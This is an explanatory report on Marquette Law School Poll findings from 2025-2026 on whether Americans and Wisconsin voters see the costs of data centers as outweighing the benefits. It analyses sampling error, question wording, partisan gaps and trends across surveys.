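# The April 2026 Marquette Poll on Data Centers: Majorities in Both Parties See Costs Above Benefits

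## Data centers, the dispute over them, and the Marquette poll

In an April 2026 Marquette Law School Poll, 69% of American adults said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits, including majorities of Republicans, independents and Democrats. The figures come from *New Marquette Law School national survey finds high approval of Iran cease-fire* (2026), a release mostly about the war with Iran and the cost of living.

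### What a data center is

A data center is a building full of computers that store data and run online services, including artificial intelligence (AI). *Data Centers FAQ* (2026), from Milwaukee public radio station WUWM, describes these computers as the servers behind the internet and everyday digital services. Wisconsin already has at least 40 data centers in operation, according to *Data Centers May Change Wisconsin's Utility Landscape* (2026), a brief from the Wisconsin Policy Forum, a research group in the state.

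AI has made data centers larger. Companies train an AI model by running enormous quantities of text, images or other data through it while adjusting its internal settings. The finished model then runs every time someone asks it a question. Both steps take huge numbers of processors, which need electricity and cooling. The industry calls the biggest sites "hyperscale" data centers. According to the Wisconsin Policy Forum, one of these can often draw a gigawatt or more at a given moment, about what a new power plant adds to the grid. The Forum says the largest centers now running use up to a million megawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as 95,000 single-family homes. A site that drew a full gigawatt around the clock would use almost nine times as much, so planned centers may use far more electricity than those already running.

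Three large projects show the scale of data center construction in Wisconsin. Microsoft has finished its first data center in Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee, and the company's president, Brad Smith, says it contains the world's most powerful supercomputer. *Microsoft Shrinks Data Center Count, Grows Footprint In Mount Pleasant* (Casey, 2026) reported that village planners had backed a revised plan for more than 5.8 million square feet there, or about 133 acres. *Port Washington residents get first look inside Wisconsin's $15-billion Vantage data center* (Campos, 2026) reported that the developer Vantage is building a $15 billion center in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, for Oracle and for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Meta, the owner of Facebook, is building a smaller one in Beaver Dam.

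### Who would pay and who would gain

Marquette asked respondents whether the benefits of data centers outweigh the costs or the reverse. The people who benefit often differ from those who bear the costs.

Electricity bills come up most often in the dispute. A utility that takes on a very large customer may need new power plants and transmission lines, and its customers generally pay for them through their rates. Wisconsin's Public Service Commission must approve both the construction and the rates. Critics fear that households will pay for equipment that only the data centers needed. We Energies, one of the state's utilities, has proposed a separate rate meant to make very large users cover their full share, though the Wisconsin Policy Forum reports that skeptics remain concerned about the plan. The Forum also raises the possibility that a utility will build plants and demand will then fall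 short of projections, in which case someone would still have to pay for the plants.

Data centers also use water for cooling, as do many of the power plants that supply them. If a site needs new water mains, the local utility's other customers may share the expense unless the developer pays. But if the utility's sales have been falling, a big new customer could lower the price per gallon by spreading fixed costs over more gallons.

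Land use and noise concern the neighbors, who would live beside very large buildings, hear cooling fans and backup generators, and put up with years of construction traffic. People a county away would notice little of this.

Taxpayers across the state have a stake because companies are exempt from the 5% state sales tax on what they buy to build and equip data centers. The journalist Tom Kertscher put the revenue Wisconsin stands to lose at more than $2 billion. A Republican legislature and a Democratic governor, Tony Evers, approved the exemption in the 2023-25 state budget.

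Some complaints are about how decisions get made. The Center for Water Policy (2026) at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee has drafted model legislation for states with five goals, two of which are better planning and more public disclosure. The other three concern utility bills, energy and water efficiency, and money for water management.

The most visible benefit is construction work, which goes largely to union members, at least in southeastern Wisconsin. In *Data Centers Power Wisconsin Construction Boom Despite Public Backlash*, the head of a labor-management association told Schulz (2026) that the Mount Pleasant and Port Washington sites are "essentially 100 percent union construction". There are far fewer permanent jobs. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reports about 550 full-time engineers, technicians and support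 staff at the finished center, compared with about 10,000 people who helped build it.

Data centers bring in property tax for local governments. Business groups quoted by WisPolitics, a state politics news service, stress this revenue and the demand that the projects create for water, sewer and fiber-optic lines. The tax base grows in the town or village that hosts the center, which helps explain why a local board may welcome a project that people in the next township dislike.

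Data centers also run AI services, whose users may live anywhere, as may the shareholders of the companies that sell them. Most people in a national survey probably have no hyperscale center nearby, and they judge the matter from their bills, the news and their opinions of AI.

### The pollster and its two series

Marquette University's law school founded the poll in 2012, and Charles Franklin has directed it from the start. Franklin is a professor of law and public policy with a doctorate in political science, and he served from 2002 to 2020 on the ABC News desk that projects election winners. These details are in WisPolitics' *Marquette Law School* (2026), which reprints a press release from the school. According to the release, the forecaster Nate Silver's site ranked the poll second among more than 500 American pollsters. The school's alumni fund pays for the surveys. Franklin's team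 designs the questionnaire and analyzes the results, while SSRS, a research firm in Pennsylvania, conducts the interviews.

The poll has two series, one of registered voters in Wisconsin and one, begun in 2019, of adults across the country, whether or not they vote. The methodology statements for the April national survey (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026) and the August Wisconsin survey (Marquette Law School Poll, 2026) show how much the designs differ.

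| | National, April 8-16, 2026 | Wisconsin, August 12-20, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults in the 50 states | Registered voters in Wisconsin |
| Interviews | 982 | 891 |
| Source of respondents | SSRS panel | 664 from the voter list, 227 from the SSRS panel |
| Method | Online | 797 online, 94 by telephone |
| Margin of error | ±3.4 points | ±4 points; ±5.7 for questions put to half the sample |

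About 22% of the weighted April national sample was not registered to vote. Comparing a national figure with a later Wisconsin figure therefore does not show a trend, even when the question is nearly the same.

Wisconsin is still a useful place to watch because its electorate is close to evenly divided. The Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026) reported that the two candidates for governor were tied at 44% among registered voters in August. CBS News' *Democrat David Crowley wins Wisconsin governor's race, defeating Trump ally Tom Tiffany* (2026) reported Crowley's victory in November. Wisconsin voters also have actual projects to argue about, and developers or local officials have canceled or shelved some of them after public opposition, including in DeForest and Menomonie. Marquette asked the state's voters the cost-benefit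 question five times between October 2025 and August 2026, often enough to show changes in opinion. However, Wisconsin is not representative of the country, since its voters have probably heard much more about data centers than most Americans have.

### How to read the percentages

The national survey draws on a probability panel, a standing group of people recruited by random selection. The polling firm SSRS recruits most members by drawing addresses at random from the Postal Service's list and inviting someone at each address to join. It recruits others through random telephone samples, and it invites a sample of the members to take each new survey. Many cheaper online polls instead use volunteers who signed up because they like taking surveys or want the rewards, so the chance that a given adult would be included is unknown. In Wisconsin, SSRS combines the panel with the state's voter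 list. SSRS's *Marquette University Law School Wisconsin Polls* explains that the panel helps cover people who are not yet on the list, since Wisconsin lets voters register on election day.

More than half of the panelists invited in April completed the survey, but the response rate was 2.56% when counting everyone who had earlier declined to be recruited or to join. Nonresponse can leave even a randomly selected sample unbalanced, so pollsters weight the results, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less until the sample matches the population on known characteristics. High school graduates without any college made up 36% of April's respondents but only 28% of adults, so each counted, on average, as about 0.8 of a person. SSRS weighted by age, sex, education, race, region, party and recalled 2024 vote, among other things. If people who distrust technology companies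 were more willing to take the survey than otherwise similar people who do not, weighting on these characteristics would not fully correct for the difference.

The margin of error covers only random sampling error. For the April survey it is 3.4 points, meaning that if SSRS repeated the survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3.4 points of the true figure. The calculation is 1.96 × √(1.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 982) ≈ 0.034, where 982 is the number of interviews, 0.5 represents an even split (the least certain case), 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence, and 1.2 adjusts for the precision lost to weighting. The same formula gives wider margins for smaller groups, a little over 5 points for Republicans or for Democrats and about 9 for independents.

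The independents are so few because Marquette's party figures evidently count leaners, people who call themselves independent but say they are closer to one party, with that party. Only people who lean neither way remain as "independents". Before leaners are assigned to a party, the April sample is 34% Republican, 30% Democratic and 36% independent. Afterwards it is 43%, 41% and 15%. President Trump's approval in April was 78% among Republicans, 20% among independents and 6% among Democrats. Weighted by the second set of shares, those figures average to the 39% that Marquette reported for all adults; weighted by the first set, they average to about 36%.

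A forced choice is a question that offers only two answers and no "not sure". In Wisconsin, Marquette asks which of two statements about data centers "comes closer to your opinion, even if neither is exactly right". Nearly everyone picks one. When a question does let people say they have no opinion, many do. In the August survey, 38% said they had not heard enough about Crowley, a major party's candidate for governor, to have an opinion. A forced choice shows which way people lean, but it mixes settled views with ones formed on the spot.

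A question's wording can tilt the answers either way, and the standard way to check is a split-sample test. The pollster randomly splits respondents in half and gives each half a different version of a question. Since the halves differ only by chance, any gap between their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the wording. Marquette ran such a test in April, naming Google and Meta in one version and no company in the other. Its August survey in Wisconsin split the sample too, but to make room for more topics. Only a random half got the data center questions, so those results have a wider margin of error, 5.7 points.

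### Two meanings of "bipartisan"

People call an opinion bipartisan when a majority in each party holds it, or when the parties do not differ. Suppose 55% of a town's Republicans and 95% of its Democrats think a new stadium would cost more than it is worth. Majorities in both parties hold this view, but the parties are 40 points apart, so a local paper could truthfully report either that they agree or that they are deeply divided.

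Franklin, the poll's director, has used both senses. In October 2025, when the party figures in Wisconsin were within three points of each other, The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) quoted him as saying that "there is no difference by party across this". In April 2026, Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026) quoted him describing "pretty much bipartisan skepticism" in the state and the nation. National majorities in both parties said at that time that the costs were greater than the benefits, but the share was 14 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

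In the rest of this report, "bipartisan skepticism" means only that a majority of Republicans and a majority of Democrats say the costs of data centers are greater than the benefits. The partisan gap is the percentage of Democrats who say this minus the percentage of Republicans who do. Because the gap combines the sampling error of both groups, its margin of error is larger than either group's, between 7 and 8 points in a survey like April's. A three-point gap in such a survey doesn't establish whether the parties differ or agree.

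## What the April 2026 national survey asked and found

Between April 8 and 16, 2026, the Marquette Law School Poll asked 982 American adults whether the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits. 69% said the costs are greater, 30% said the benefits are greater, and about 0.5% skipped the question. Half of the respondents finished the whole questionnaire, which was mostly about other subjects, within about 18 minutes, so few can have spent more than seconds on data centers.

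### The people who answered

SSRS emailed members of its panel a link to the survey and paid those who finished with an electronic gift card. Everyone answered in English and online, so adults who never use the internet could not take part. SSRS tries to compensate with a statistical model that gives more weight to the internet users who most resemble them. The firm discarded 11 completed surveys because the respondents finished in under four and a half minutes. These details come from the Marquette Law School Poll's methodology statement.

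The poll's data center percentages are for all adults, although some news reports have called the respondents voters. In the question-by-question results, Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law School Supreme Court Poll April 8* (2026), 26% said they had not voted in the 2024 election, and only 56% said they were certain to vote in November 2026. Marquette analyzed registered and likely voters separately on some other questions, such as which party's candidate they would choose for Congress.

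The weighted counts in the published tables add up to about 964 people, 18 fewer than the 982 Marquette interviewed. Weighted counts do not have to add up to the number of interviews, though in January both totals were 1,003. Marquette may have dropped some people after SSRS calculated the weights, because SSRS's own report counts 1,010 respondents, 28 more than Marquette's. If the weights originally added up to 1,010, those 28 people must have had a combined weight of about 46, which is plausible if they belonged to groups that rarely answer surveys. This explanation is a guess, but the discrepancy has little effect on the margin of error, which would be 3.5 points with 964 people instead of 3.4 with 982.

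### Two versions of the question

Marquette randomly split the sample in half. One half read that "tech companies like Google and Meta (Facebook)" were investing billions of dollars in data centers around the country to run artificial intelligence and other applications. The other half read the same sentence with just "companies" in place of that phrase. Both halves then had to choose whether the benefits of the data centers outweigh the costs or the costs outweigh the benefits.

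| Weighted number of people | Google and Meta named | "Companies" only | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs outweigh benefits | 340 | 328 | 668 |
| Benefits outweigh costs | 132 | 160 | 292 |
| Skipped | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 473 | 492 | 965 |
| Share saying costs are greater | 72% | 67% | 69% |

The headline figure is the last column: 668 ÷ 965 ≈ 69%. (Rounding accounts for the one extra person in the total.)

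Before rounding, the two halves differ by 5.2 points. If the wording had no effect and 69.2% of people would say "costs" under either version, the standard error, or the typical size of the difference created by random assignment and sampling, would be √(1.2 × 0.692 × 0.308 × (1/473 + 1/492)) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points. The 1.2 adjusts for weighting, as in the margin of error for the whole survey. Chance would then produce a difference of at least 5.2 points, in either direction, about 11% of the time. Pollsters usually call a difference statistically significant only if that figure is below 5%, which here would require a difference of more than 6.4 points (1.96 standard errors). Marquette therefore combined the two halves.

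That decision was reasonable, but the test doesn't show that the companies' names made no difference. The results fit anything from a one-point drop in the share saying "costs" to a rise of nearly 12 points. If the names did add five points, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in three.

The test is also hard to interpret because Marquette changed several words at once. The new wording called the companies "tech" companies and named Google and Meta, which have very different reputations. In the same survey, 56% viewed Google favorably and 37% unfavorably, compared with 28% and 63% for Meta. Naming Meta may have led more people to answer "costs," while naming Google may have partly offset that effect.

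The main finding doesn't depend much on whether the question named companies. Two-thirds of the people who saw no company names still said the costs of data centers were greater than the benefits. Both versions mentioned AI, and it would have been more interesting to test a version that didn't. Most respondents thought AI was bad for society, so some may have been judging AI more than the data centers.

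### Republicans, independents and Democrats

By party, 62% of Republicans, 73% of independents and 76% of Democrats said the costs were greater. The Marquette Law School Poll counted people who lean toward a party with that party, as its breakdowns by group confirm. In the release, the share of independents who had heard a lot about the Iran war is 51%, which matches the figure in the breakdowns for people who lean to neither party. If leaners were counted as independents, the share would be 71%.

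The weighted sample has 414 Republicans, 400 Democrats and 149 independents. For the percentages reported for these groups, the margins of error are about 5 points for each party and 8 for independents. These margins are approximate because they use weighted counts and assume that weighting reduces precision as much in each group as in the whole sample.

Even at the low end of its margin of error, the Republican figure is about 57%, so April's result comfortably meets the definition of bipartisan skepticism. The 14-point partisan gap has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the gap is real, but its true size could be anywhere from 7 to 21 points. The sample is too small for the three-point difference between independents and Democrats to be meaningful.

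The 14-point gap between the parties on data centers is modest for this survey. A special tax on billionaires also had majority support in both parties, but the gap was 35 points, with 56% of Republicans and 91% of Democrats in favor. The parties were about 8 points apart on building a permanent base on the moon, a subject with much less political history. Perhaps the gap on data centers was modest because most people had not yet heard their own party's leaders take a clear position, though Marquette didn't ask about that.

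### Ideology, age, income, education and region

The Marquette Law School Poll's release gives no percentages for other groups. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to say that the costs were greater, but majorities of every ideological group said so. Age, income, education and region were only slightly related to the answers. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that majorities of both men and women said the costs were greater.

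Opinion could vary noticeably with age or schooling and still appear "only slightly related" to them in a sample of this size. The sample had 167 people aged 18 to 29 and 316 aged 60 or over, so those two groups would have to differ by more than 9 points to rule out chance. The threshold is about the same between people with incomes under $30,000 and those with $100,000 or more. It is about 14 points between people who didn't finish high school and those with postgraduate education, because only 85 people in the sample didn't finish high school.

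The claim about ideology also needs care because the sample has 137 people who call themselves very conservative, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points. A result of 54%, for example, would be a majority of those respondents but weak evidence that most very conservative Americans agree.

Answers vary only weakly with age, income and education, so errors in the sample's mix of these groups would have little effect on the national figure of 69%. Party matters more, but even an error in the party mix would not change the total much. If the sample had five points too many Democrats and five points too few Republicans, correcting the error would lower the 69% by only 0.7 points, since the two groups differ by 14 points (0.05 × 14 = 0.7).

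A more worrying possibility, which weighting cannot fix, is that skeptics were more willing to take the survey than otherwise similar people. But the imbalance would have to be large to create a false majority. About 2.3 people said "costs" for every one who said "benefits", so if the country were evenly split, skeptics would have to have been about 2.3 times as likely to end up in the sample. Among Republicans the ratio is about 1.6. SSRS did not present the survey as being about data centers, so an imbalance of either size seems unlikely, but one that shifted the results by a few points is quite possible.

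### The change since January

Marquette had also asked a national sample about data centers in late January. In Marquette Law School Poll's *New Marquette Law school national survey finds 60% disapprove of the work* (2026), 62% of 1,003 adults said the costs were greater and 37% said the benefits were. The April release describes opposition as increasing "among all partisan groups". This is true of the people interviewed, but whether it holds for the whole country depends on the margin of error.

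A change between two surveys, like the gap between two parties, combines the sampling error of both. For all adults, the margin of error for the change is 1.96 × √(1.2 × 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,003 + 1.2 × 0.69 × 0.31 ÷ 982) ≈ 0.046. The party rows below use the same formula and assume that January's sample had about as many people in each group as April's.

| Share saying costs are greater | January | April | Change | Margin of error for the change |
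|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 62% | 69% | +7 | ±4.6 |
| Republicans | 53% | 62% | +9 | ±7.3 |
| Independents | 65% | 73% | +8 | ±11.5 |
| Democrats | 70% | 76% | +6 | ±6.7 |

Only the rises among all adults and among Republicans are larger than their margins of error. The rise among Democrats comes close, because the published percentages are rounded and the unrounded change in the samples could have been almost 7 points. The eight-point rise among independents is well within what chance could produce in groups of about 150.

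All three groups, not only Republicans, moved in the same direction by similar amounts, and a rise of seven points in each would fit the data well. The partisan gap narrowed from 17 points to 14, but the margin of error on that change is about 10 points, so the two surveys don't show whether the parties were converging.

The rise among Republicans matters because it supports calling the skepticism bipartisan. In January, 53% of Republicans nationally said the costs were greater, but the margin of error was about 5 points, so the true figure could easily have been below half. The April survey made clear that most Republicans were skeptical.

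These comparisons assume that Marquette used the same wording both times, but it may not have. One edition of the Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law School Supreme Court Poll April 8* (2026) lists each question's results from earlier national surveys. Many questions have a row for January, but neither version of the data center question does, which suggests that January's wording was at least slightly different.

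The size of the increase depends on which April version January's question more closely resembled. If it was closer to the version without company names, the share rose from 62% to 67%, an increase of about 5 points with a margin of 5.6, which chance could explain. If it was closer to the version with Google and Meta, the increase is 10 points with a margin of 5.5, which is very unlikely to be chance. The best reading is still that the share rose, but "up seven points in three months" compares two questions that may not match.

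The surveys also don't show what caused the rise. People may have learned more about data centers and disliked what they learned. But Americans also became more pessimistic about the economy between the two surveys, as the war with Iran pushed up gasoline prices. The share calling the economy excellent or good fell from 35% to 25%, and the share expecting inflation to increase rose from 61% to 70%. Pessimistic people might be quicker to see costs in anything, including data centers, and a question about "costs" makes that easy to express. If that is part of the explanation, some of the increase could fade when prices fall.

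### Which costs, and to whom?

Marquette let respondents decide what counted as a cost. The only money it mentioned was the billions that companies were investing. Some people may have taken "costs" to mean that investment, and answered that the companies were wasting their money. Others were presumably thinking of electricity bills, water, farmland or jobs lost to AI. The 69% includes all of them, though they would want quite different things from a government. For example, a promise that households won't pay for new power plants would address worries about bills but not about jobs.

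Respondents also decided for themselves whose costs and benefits to count. Someone could think that data centers are good for the country but bad for the towns that host them, or the other way around. Marquette asked about construction "around the country", which suggests a national judgment, but a person with a project planned nearby would probably think of that one first.

Marquette's release describes the result as "opposition" to data centers, which goes a little further than the question did. Respondents compared costs with benefits, but they did not say whether anyone should stop a project or whether they would accept one nearby. Some people who think the costs are greater may not care enough to want data centers blocked, and some who think data centers are worthwhile overall may still fight one proposed next door. Support for a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centers, could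 be higher or lower than 69%.

### How strongly people feel

The question did not offer "strongly" or "somewhat" as answers, so the results cannot separate people who are angry about data centers from people who leaned slightly one way. Elsewhere in the survey, majorities of similar size differed in how strongly they held their views. A tax on billionaires had 73% support, and 77% had a favorable opinion of NASA. Nearly two-thirds of the tax's supporters favored it strongly, but fewer than half of those who liked NASA had a "very" favorable opinion. Among those who liked Google, fewer than a third chose "very favorable".

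Marquette also did not measure how much data centers matter to people compared with other issues. It asked respondents to choose the issue that mattered most to them, but the list included neither data centers nor AI. The largest group, 30%, chose inflation and the cost of living. Some of them may have been thinking of their electricity bills, but there is no way to know how many.

### People with no opinion

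Hardly anyone skipped the question, but some respondents may not have had an opinion, since "haven't heard enough" wasn't an option. When Marquette offered the same respondents that answer on other questions, 22% chose it for Secretary of State Marco Rubio, 29% for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and 32% for the Democratic Socialists of America. Data centers had been in the news for a much shorter time than some of these.

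In January, Marquette asked respondents how much they had heard about data centers in their own state, which gives some idea of how people answer when they know little about the subject. 14% had heard a lot, 43% had heard a little, and 43% had heard nothing at all. The share who said the costs outweigh the benefits was 62% among those who had heard nothing, 60% among those who had heard a little, and 71% among those who had heard a lot. About 27% of all adults (43% times 62%) had therefore heard nothing about data centers in their state but said the costs outweigh the benefits. They made up more than two-fifths of all who gave that answer.

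Not all of these people were guessing, since random answers would have split about evenly. Some had surely heard about data centers elsewhere, and others could judge from what they already thought of AI or large companies. But in the extreme case where everyone with a real view said "costs", about three-quarters of the group could have picked at random and the result would still have been 62%.

The same reasoning applies to April's headline. Suppose 40% of adults had no view and split evenly between the two answers. They would make up 20 points of the 69% who said "costs" and 20 points of the 30% who said "benefits". Actual opinion would then be 49% to 10%, so skeptics would outnumber supporters almost five to one without being a majority. The 40% is only an illustration, since Marquette did not measure the share without a view in April, but it is close to the share who had heard nothing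 in January.

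## How answers changed across Marquette's surveys

In Wisconsin, the share of registered voters who said the costs of data centers outweigh the benefits rose from 55% in October 2025 to 74% in September 2026. A majority of Republicans gave that answer in all six surveys. But the share rose much more among Democrats than among Republicans, and the partisan gap grew from 3 points to 33.

### Six surveys of Wisconsin voters

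The percentages below are the shares saying that the costs are greater.

| Survey | Voters asked | All voters | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 15-22, 2025 | 423 | 55% | 53% | 55% | 56% | 3 |
| Feb. 11-19, 2026 | 818 | 70% | 55% | 76% | 85% | 30 |
| March 11-18, 2026 | 850 | 69% | 62% | 69% | 77% | 15 |
| July 8-16, 2026 | 838 | 76% | 67% | 71% | 88% | 21 |
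| Aug. 12-20, 2026 | about 445 | 78% | 64% | 80% | 94% | 30 |
| Sept. 16-23, 2026 | — | 74% | 57% | 83% | 90% | 33 |

The percentages in the first five rows match Marquette's own releases. The Marquette Law School Poll (2025) announced the October results without party figures for data centers. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) published those figures the following February, and they match what The Center Square had reported in October, including the 56% for Democrats. The March sample size also comes from The Center Square. The October 2025 and August 2026 rows have fewer voters because Marquette asked only a random half of each sample the question.

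The last row comes from an October 20 news report, *Wisconsin Voters Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election* (Martinez, 2026), which attributed the figures to the most recent Marquette poll. That must have been the September survey, whose release *Marquette poll* (Calvi, 2026) covered on September 30. Marquette interviewed voters once more before the election, on October 14-22, but *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%* (Conway, 2026) announced those results only on October 28. According to the release's summary, voters thought Crowley would do more about data centers than Tiffany. The summary has no new cost-benefit figure, so September's 74% is the latest in the table.

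The September party figures are consistent with the total. When leaners are counted with their party, Marquette's Wisconsin samples have almost the same makeup every time, about 46% Republican, 42% Democratic and 13% independent. Weighted by those shares, 57%, 90% and 83% average to 74%. Because the makeup is so steady, the total rose because people within the parties answered differently, not because later samples had more Democrats.

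### The Microsoft clause

Marquette changed the wording of its question after October 2025. The October version told respondents that several large data centers were under construction or proposed in Wisconsin, and that Microsoft had just dropped plans for one because of local objections. From February on, the question had the same opening and the same two answers but did not mention Microsoft. The biggest jump in the series, 15 points, coincides with this change.

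The clause could have pushed answers in either direction. It told people that a community had objected to a data center and that a large company had given in, which might have made the objections seem reasonable. If so, the clause raised the share saying "costs" in October, and the true increase by February was more than 15 points. But it may instead have reassured people that communities could stop projects they did not want, or reminded them that the state could lose investment. In that case, removing the clause caused part of the 15-point increase. The first effect seems more likely, since the clause gave respondents a reason to be wary and no direct reason to be enthusiastic, but this is a guess because Marquette did not run a split-sample test of the clause.

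The change in wording probably doesn't explain most of the jump, whichever direction it pushed answers. Between October and February, the share saying "costs" rose by 29 points among Democrats and by 2 among Republicans. The mention of Microsoft could explain that only if it had a large effect on Democrats and almost none on Republicans. In Marquette's national test in April, naming Google and Meta changed the total by 5 points, which could be due to chance. The Wisconsin figure also kept rising after February, even though the wording stayed the same.

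The 15-point rise in four months is less certain than it sounds. A cautious reader could leave out October and start the series in February, at 70%. The trend from there is much flatter, but skepticism is high throughout.

### How much of the movement is noise

The Wisconsin samples are less precise than their size suggests, because the weighting is heavier than in the national survey. February's 818 interviews had a margin of error of 4.3 points, compared with 3.4 for an unweighted random sample of that size. October's half-sample had a margin of 6.4 points, so the true figure that month could have been from an even split to a little over 60%.

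Combining the sampling error of both surveys gives the 15-point increase from October to February a margin of error of about 7.5 points. The true increase could have been as small as 7 points or as large as 23, leaving aside any effect of the question wording.

None of the later changes is as clear as that one. The 1-point drop from February to March is too small to be meaningful. The 7-point rise from March to July slightly exceeds its margin of error, which is about 6 points if Marquette asked all 850 voters the question in March. In August the Marquette Law School Poll said opposition had "inched up further", from 76% to 78%, but the margin for that change is 6 points. The 4-point drop in September is also within the margin. August therefore may not have been a peak, and September is weak evidence of a decline.

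The average rose from 69.5% in the February and March surveys to 76% in the July, August and September surveys, a difference of 6.5 points with a margin of error of about 4. So there was a second increase, roughly between March and July, this time with identical question wording. Marquette also polled the state in May, but its trend tables on data centers have no result for that month, so the timing can't be narrowed down.

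Another question from the same surveys gives some reassurance that the samples were comparable. In October 2025 and August 2026, Marquette asked half of each sample whether businesses should have to provide paid family leave. Support was 77% in October and 78% in August, and it stayed at 64% among Republicans and 93% among Democrats. If the later sample had happened to be less friendly to business in general, support for paid leave would presumably have risen too. It barely moved, while the share saying that data centers cost more than they are worth rose by 23 points.

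The change also appears to have reached every part of the state, though Marquette drew the regions a little differently in the two surveys and the regional samples are small. In October the share saying "costs" ranged from 50% in the Green Bay media market to 63% around Madison. In February it ranged from 62% in the Milwaukee area outside the city to 80% in the city, with 67% around Green Bay and Appleton and 75% around Madison. The February share was also about the same among voters who had heard a lot about data centers (74%) and those who had heard nothing at all (73%).

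### Did a bad economy cause it?

There are more Wisconsin surveys than national ones, so the Wisconsin surveys are a better test of whether pessimism about the economy made people more skeptical of data centers.

The explanation does not account for the first and larger increase. In October 2025, 28% of Wisconsin voters said they were better off than a year earlier and 30% said they were worse off. By February those figures were 32% and 30%, and half of voters said gasoline had become cheaper. Opinion of data centers worsened sharply while voters felt, if anything, slightly better about their own finances.

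The economic explanation fits the second increase better. In July, 18% said they were better off and 39% worse off, and the share saying "costs" had risen to 76%. But voters' finances had already begun to look worse in March, after the war with Iran started, and opinion of data centers hadn't changed then. The economy may have added a few points over the summer, but it can't explain the earlier rise to 70% in Wisconsin.

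### The partisan gap

In October 2025 Democrats were 3 points more likely than Republicans to say that the costs were greater. This is the least precise figure in the series because it comes from only about 195 Republicans and 178 Democrats. Its margin of error is 1.96 × √(1.8 × (0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 195 + 0.56 × 0.44 ÷ 178)) ≈ 0.136, or about 14 points, where 1.8 adjusts for the precision lost to weighting. The true gap could have been anywhere from 17 points with Democrats more skeptical to 11 points with Republicans more skeptical.

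February's 30-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points. Even the low end of that range, 22 points, is above the high end of October's, so the parties moved apart that winter. The change in wording again complicates the comparison, but it would need to have affected the parties very differently to produce a gap this large.

The gap then fell to 15 points in March and rose to 21, 30 and 33 in the next three surveys. The margin of error for a change in the gap between two surveys is usually 11 points or more, so each change may not have its own cause. If the true gap had been about 26 points in all five surveys of 2026, chance would produce results this scattered between 1% and 8% of the time, depending on whether all voters or only half got the question in March and September. Sampling error alone is therefore an unlikely but possible explanation. Most of the scatter comes from March,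 when Democrats were 8 points less skeptical than in February and Republicans were 7 points more skeptical. No obvious event in those four weeks would explain why the parties moved closer together.

Skepticism among Republicans rose and then fell. In July the Marquette Law School Poll reported that skepticism had "grown steadily among Republicans", from 53% to 55%, 62% and 67%. The 12-point increase from February to July is larger than its margin of error of about 9 points. The figure then dropped to 64% in August and 57% in September. The 10-point drop from July to September is about the size of its margin of error, 9 to 11 points, so it may not be real. If it is, Republicans ended the series close to where they started.

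The trend among Democrats is much clearer. The share saying "costs" was 56% in October 2025 and never below 77% afterwards. It reached 94% in August, so the gap between the parties can't widen much more unless Republicans change their minds. The surveys include too few independents to track reliably from one survey to the next. The October figure for independents is based on about 55 people, and the margin of error for the change from October to February is 20 points, though Marquette described their opposition as having "surged by 21 percentage points" over that period.

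Most of the total increase came from Democrats. They moved 34 points from October 2025 to September 2026 and make up 42% of the sample, so they account for about 14 points of the 19-point rise in the total. Independents account for nearly 4 points and Republicans for not quite 2. From October 2025 to July 2026, Republicans account for more of the rise, about 6 points out of 21, but Democrats still account for about 13.

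The parties differed by 30 points on data centers, but they were much further apart on some other questions in Marquette's August survey. For example, 92% of Democrats supported an additional tax on millionaires, while 72% of Republicans opposed it. The closest match was paid family leave, where the results were nearly the same as for data centers, with 64% of Republicans and 93% of Democrats in favor. On both issues, majorities of the two parties were on the same side, but a much larger share of Republicans than Democrats disagreed with the majority.

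Over the whole year, a majority of Wisconsin Republicans were very probably skeptical. The Republican average across the six surveys is 60%, with a margin of about 3 points. Three of the surveys are too uncertain to show a majority on their own. The Republican figure was 53% in October, with a margin of about 9 points, and 55% in February, with a margin of about 6. September's 57% is also too close to half to be sure of a majority if Marquette asked only part of the sample.

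### From "no difference by party" to a divide

Franklin's descriptions of the results changed along with the numbers. When he said in October 2025 that party made no difference, he connected it to the fact that the issue was new and candidates had not campaigned on it. People then had no signal from their own side to follow. In February his team's release said that "a large partisan divide has emerged". Soon afterwards he described the 55% of Republicans who saw greater costs as a problem for developers, telling Wisconsin Radio Network's *New Marquette Law School Poll Regarding Data Centers* (2026) that Republican opinion was "hardly a ringing endorsement". (The network gave the share of Republicans who saw greater benefits as 45%, which was October's figure. February's was 43%.)

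In the March survey, the gap had halved and 62% of Republicans said the costs were greater. By April he was calling the skepticism more or less bipartisan, Wisconsin Public Radio (2026) reported. His remarks are consistent with one another, but a reader who saw only one of them would get a misleading picture. In Wisconsin Radio Network's *Marquette poll shows increased opposition to AI data centers*, he said opposition had been rising among Republicans and independents. Between October and March it rose more among Democrats, by 21 points, than among independents (14) or Republicans (9). In October 2026 Martinez still called the opposition "widespread and bipartisan", just before giving the party figures with the widest gap in the series.

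Franklin's point about campaigns implies that the parties would separate once politicians took sides. They did, but the race for governor can't have been the main cause. In February, when the gap was already 30 points, only 8% of Wisconsin voters had heard a lot about that race and 35% had heard nothing. Voters more likely took their cues from national politics. President Trump has strongly supported data centers, and Democrats who dislike him may have come to dislike the projects too. Marquette's questions can't confirm this, and Democrats may have had other reasons.

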